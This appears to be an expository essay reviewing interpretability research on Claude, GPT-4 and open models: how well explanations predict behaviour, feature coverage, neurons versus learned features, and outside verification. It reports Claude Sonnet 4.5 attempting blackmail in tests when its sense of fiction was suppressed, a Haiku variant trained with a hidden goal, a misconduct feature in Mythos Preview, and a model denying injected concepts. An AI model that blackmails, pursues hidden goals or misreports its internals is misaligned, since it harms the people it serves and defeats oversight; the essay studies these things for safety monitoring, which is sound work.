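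testingthewaters proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. The addition graph fails this test, because anyone who reads "36 + 59" expects 95, and the graph adds only a prediction of what Haiku would answer with some features switched off. The graph of the cosine problem passes, because it led the researchers to expect that a different hint would produce a different cosine. The account of line breaks also passes, because nobody would guess from reading a piece of prose that inserting "@@" could disrupt Haiku's counting. OpenAI's toxic persona feature passes at least for models fine-tuned on bad data, because it became more active before their answers turned bad.

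testingthewaters would also like to see explanations tried on jailbreaks, on gibberish and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The developers' studies contain a few jailbreaks and very little of the rest.

No study has ruled out a behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs of Anthropic's test, but a model that attempted it in 1.7% of runs would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did sometimes attempt blackmail when researchers suppressed its representation of the scenario as fictional.

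To do better than counting, researchers would have to show that nothing in the model leads to the behavior, or that anything that does lead to it stays inactive on every input that matters. Templeton and colleagues hoped in 2024 to make a claim of this kind, asking whether suppressing certain features could give high assurance that Claude would not help anyone make chemical or biological weapons. More broadly, they hoped interpretability could become a "test set for safety", which would show whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in use.

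Showing that something is absent from a model requires features that keep their meanings on inputs unlike those the autoencoder was trained on. The Sonnet team found two encouraging signs of this. Features learned from text also responded to images, and the feature for security flaws responded both to discussions of such flaws and to flawed code, so an autoencoder trained on discussions of a danger might also detect the danger itself. But showing absence also requires a nearly complete list of the model's features, and the Sonnet list was far from complete.

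### Boroughs, chemical elements and a billion features

Templeton and colleagues tested the list using families of concepts whose members anyone can look up. They gave Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on its last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether the concept was the main thing the explanation described. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists would not count as a Feynman feature, but one for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just barely count.

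The team found features for about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest autoencoder. Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, so the autoencoder had missed a good part of the model's knowledge of London at the layer the team studied.

The researchers then tested what determines whether a concept gets its own feature, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. It depended mostly on how often the concept's name occurs in text. Frequently mentioned elements nearly always had a feature, and obscure ones did not. For all three sizes of autoencoder, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens.

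This gives a rule for how large an autoencoder has to be. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live features, and the largest Sonnet autoencoder had about 12 million:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 83$$

A billion tokens is not much text for a language model, since Anthropic trained the Haiku transcoder alone on about 16 billion. So a shortfall of about 80 times leaves out many things a model could have learned.

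The rule is less precise than the arithmetic suggests because the team measured frequency by searching for a name with a space on either side, which miscounts words such as "lead". An autoencoder can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, if it has one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, it can represent New York City by activating both. But researchers won't find a New York City feature in that autoencoder, so they can't build a monitor on one.

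Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether what matters is how often a concept appears in Sonnet's training text or in the autoencoder's, because the two were so similar. If it is the autoencoder's, developers can add text about whatever worries them to its training data. Anthropic did this for the Haiku variant with a hidden goal, training its transcoder on text that included the documents describing that goal. This doesn't help with concepts no one has thought of.

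If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in training, the text an autoencoder needs also grows in proportion to its number of features. Compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so it grows with the square of the number of features. If the share of dead features stayed the same, 83 times as many live features would take about 7,000 times the compute. OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4 suggest slower growth, with compute proportional to the number of features to the power 1.65, which gives about 1,500 times. OpenAI expected the trend to become steeper.

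Those figures are for one layer. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that even that layer had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with 2024 methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They called this untenable and suggested autoencoders that run only in part on each token or that learn rare features from less data. They had no estimate of how many features exist and did not know how to recognize a complete set.

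Someone would still have to interpret each feature in a complete list. One person spending a minute on each of the 12 million live features, and working 2,000 hours a year, would need a century. Language models can write the descriptions instead, but researchers then have to trust that the descriptions are accurate.

Anthropic's later tools avoid the compute problem because they don't build a list of a model's concepts. The Jacobian lens scores words, and the verbalizer describes one activation at a time, sometimes with made-up details. Neither measures what share of a model's concepts researchers have seen, so the borough test remains one of the few direct measurements of coverage in a commercial model.

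### Why variance explained can mislead

Most of the studies report a different figure, variance explained, which measures how closely a reconstruction matches the model's original activations. It was at least 65% for the Sonnet autoencoders and 60% to 80% for the finished natural language autoencoders. These percentages are not the share of the model that researchers understood.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first depends on the language of the text and has a variance of 9. The second depends on whether the user is lying and has a variance of 1. A reconstruction that copies only the first number explains 90% of the variance but loses all information about lying. The directions that the Jacobian lens finds in Claude carry at most a tenth of the variation but have a large effect on reasoning, which shows that this kind of loss can happen in practice.

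Rare concepts hardly affect the variance explained. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens and accounts for a tenth of the variation on that token, missing it lowers the variance explained by about one part in ten billion. An autoencoder could miss a million such concepts and score 64.99% instead of 65%. An autoencoder can therefore score well on variance explained and still fail the borough test.

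An accurate reconstruction may also be built from the wrong features, as it was for most of the designs tested in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Even a small reconstruction error can make a model much worse at predicting text. When one layer of GPT-4 was replaced with its reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

The figure can also understate how much was understood. OpenAI's researchers suspected that part of GPT-4's activations was close to random noise, which does not need explaining. Each figure also applies only to the part of the network that the tool covered. The Sonnet figure describes one layer. The transcoder for Haiku reproduced nearly four-fifths of what the MLP layers computed, but it did not model how the attention layers choose which tokens to draw on.

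### Neurons or learned features

These coverage figures count learned features, on the assumption that a model's own neurons are too tangled to use as units. If neurons can be used, developers don't need to train a dictionary, and the 2024 compute estimate becomes much less relevant. The 2026 debate over neurons therefore bears on how much of a model developers can understand.

Arora and colleagues tested neurons on a simple grammatical choice. Given "The secretaries near the cars", a model should continue with "have" and not "has". The researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons or features that is enough to make this choice, in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. They measured a circuit C by its faithfulness:

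$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. m(M) is the result for the whole model, m(C) is the result when the researchers hold everything outside the circuit at its average value, and m(∅) is the result when they hold everything at its average. If these are 5, 4.8 and 1, the faithfulness is 3.8 divided by 4, or 0.95. The researchers also checked that removing the circuit destroys the model's preference for the right verb.

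About 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests, so neurons were as compact as sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favored features partly because researchers often looked at the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, instead of at the neurons. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate attribution method closed the remaining gap.

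The researchers then repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same model. Their program picked out 257 neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name other states' capitals. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made Llama answer with the state instead of its capital. The six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

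Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons in modern models can be understood one by one. By this account, a neuron that seems to do unrelated things usually began with one job and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Besides the roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B with one main job, Cammarata estimates that another 7% or so have two related jobs and that only about 2% to 4% of all neurons are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

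Better models explain some of that jump, but so do better tools and a looser definition of a single job. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on where one draws the line. The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues has a firmer test, which uses descriptions of neurons to predict their activity on new text. A model that read only a neuron's description could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. AI agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results show that the descriptions can predict what a neuron will do, but they don't test predictions of what the model will do.

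The 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues measured after ablating an open model's weaker neurons may not be negligible, judging by GPT-4's reconstructed layer. inneratom-ai allowed other models the same 2.9% and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Anthropic's transcoder described an average token in Haiku with 235 features. The comparison is loose, since the models differ and the transcoder loses about a fifth of what the MLP layers compute, but it shows that features describe a token with far fewer units than neurons do, though less exactly.

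inneratom-ai also found that part of the neatness in two models of the same general type came from the component that sends each token to a few of the model's many blocks. Neurons look selective partly because that component has already sorted the tokens for them. The check has not yet covered the model Goodfire used, where this sorting may work differently.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap answered two objections to studying neurons besides the one about unrelated inputs. Researchers had thought that models represent a concept differently from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers would have nothing in common. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Researchers had also found that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that one usually has to change many neurons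 to make a model get a fact wrong, but found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact.

In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks in open models. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge and then test it with questions. Most of the methods they examined appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so wrong answers may not rule out that the model still has the knowledge.

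### What the neuron results change

The new work most weakens the case for the method used on Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues replaced Haiku's neurons with 30 million learned features because they thought neurons were unsuitable for tracing, and they accepted large errors as a result. A graph built from neurons has no error nodes, since it uses the model's own parts. It also needs no dictionary of learned features, so researchers could build one for every new flagship model or for each snapshot during training.

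Lindsey and colleagues' best evidence for the intermediate step was a change in Haiku's own answer, from Austin to Sacramento, which happened whatever one thinks of their units. Arora and colleagues found the same step in a different model with different units, so it is less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder. Their method and Anthropic's both hold attention patterns fixed when assigning credit, so neither can explain why a model attends to one token over another.

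The claim that neurons are "already clean" weakens the Sonnet study less than it seems to, because the study's autoencoders worked on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a reason why both sides could be right. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so it needs to pack features together, but doing the same among the neurons would add too much interference for too little gain. If that is correct, developers may need learned features for the residual stream and can read the MLP layers directly.

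The Sonnet paper's comparison of neurons with features does look weaker. Templeton and colleagues examined 50 random neurons and 50 random features, and found the neurons much harder to interpret because they were typically active in several unrelated contexts. They judged the neurons by what makes them fire, which the newer work criticizes. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on Claude with the newer tools.

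A more serious challenge to the Sonnet study concerns directions, not neurons. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a model do four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. If a direction stood for one concept, increasing its strength should produce more of that concept. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each work for their own task but steer the model toward an unrelated one when added together.

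Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, so the result shows that this can happen, not how often it happens to the features an autoencoder finds. But Anthropic saw something similar in Mythos Preview, where moderately increasing a feature for misconduct sometimes produced misconduct and increasing it further produced refusals. A label that fits a feature at its ordinary strength may not fit at ten times that strength, which many of the steering demonstrations used.

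### Checking private models from outside

Nearly everything known about the internals of Claude and GPT-4 comes from employees of the companies that sell them, who choose which examples to publish. Templeton and colleagues say they picked the four features they tested closely because their meanings were straightforward, and that the four are not representative. The Haiku cases come from the quarter of prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight.

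When researchers choose from a very large set of features, some may seem to match a concept only by accident. If each feature had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, about 1,200 of 12 million features would match. Neuroscientists know this problem from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis falsely indicated brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

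*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same weakness. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

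By that standard, the developers' evidence is uneven. A random network still passes along some information about its input words, so a feature that responds to a particular word proves little. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to several languages and to photographs, which is much less likely to happen by chance. Some of the evidence also comes from random samples, which helps. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and Lindsey and colleagues tested planned rhymes in 25 random poems. Most of the safety-related findings are not backed by random samples.

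Developers can reply, largely correctly, that they have published their methods and that other people have repeated them on open models. Neuronpedia hosts attribution-graph replications by researchers from five organizations. Ferreira da Silva reports in a forum post that others have replicated many of the key Jacobian lens results on Qwen3.6-27B. Elie's *J-space, open models* extends the work to questions such as when the structure forms during training, though an AI model designed and ran much of that project and Elie claims no expertise in the field.

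Viswanath went beyond replication by applying Anthropic's natural language autoencoders to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and splitting injected concepts into the part that the Jacobian lens can detect and the remainder. The model generated text denying that the remainder had been injected, yet the remainder still affected it. This suggests that asking a model what it represents may not give a reliable answer.

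These replications make it unlikely that the methods only seem to work because Anthropic chose the examples. They cannot confirm a particular claim about Claude, such as how often Opus 4.6 represents that it is in a test, because checking it requires weights that outsiders do not have. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary on the Jacobian lens doesn't independently confirm such claims either, because they examined Anthropic's reasoning and results but did not run experiments on Claude.

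Outsiders can check a claim about a private model in two ways. The developer can give them access, as Anthropic began to do with six METR staff in October 2026. Or researchers can derive a prediction that any customer can test by prompting the model. One such prediction was that "@@" would affect Haiku's line breaks, and customers had about four months to test it before Anthropic retired the model.
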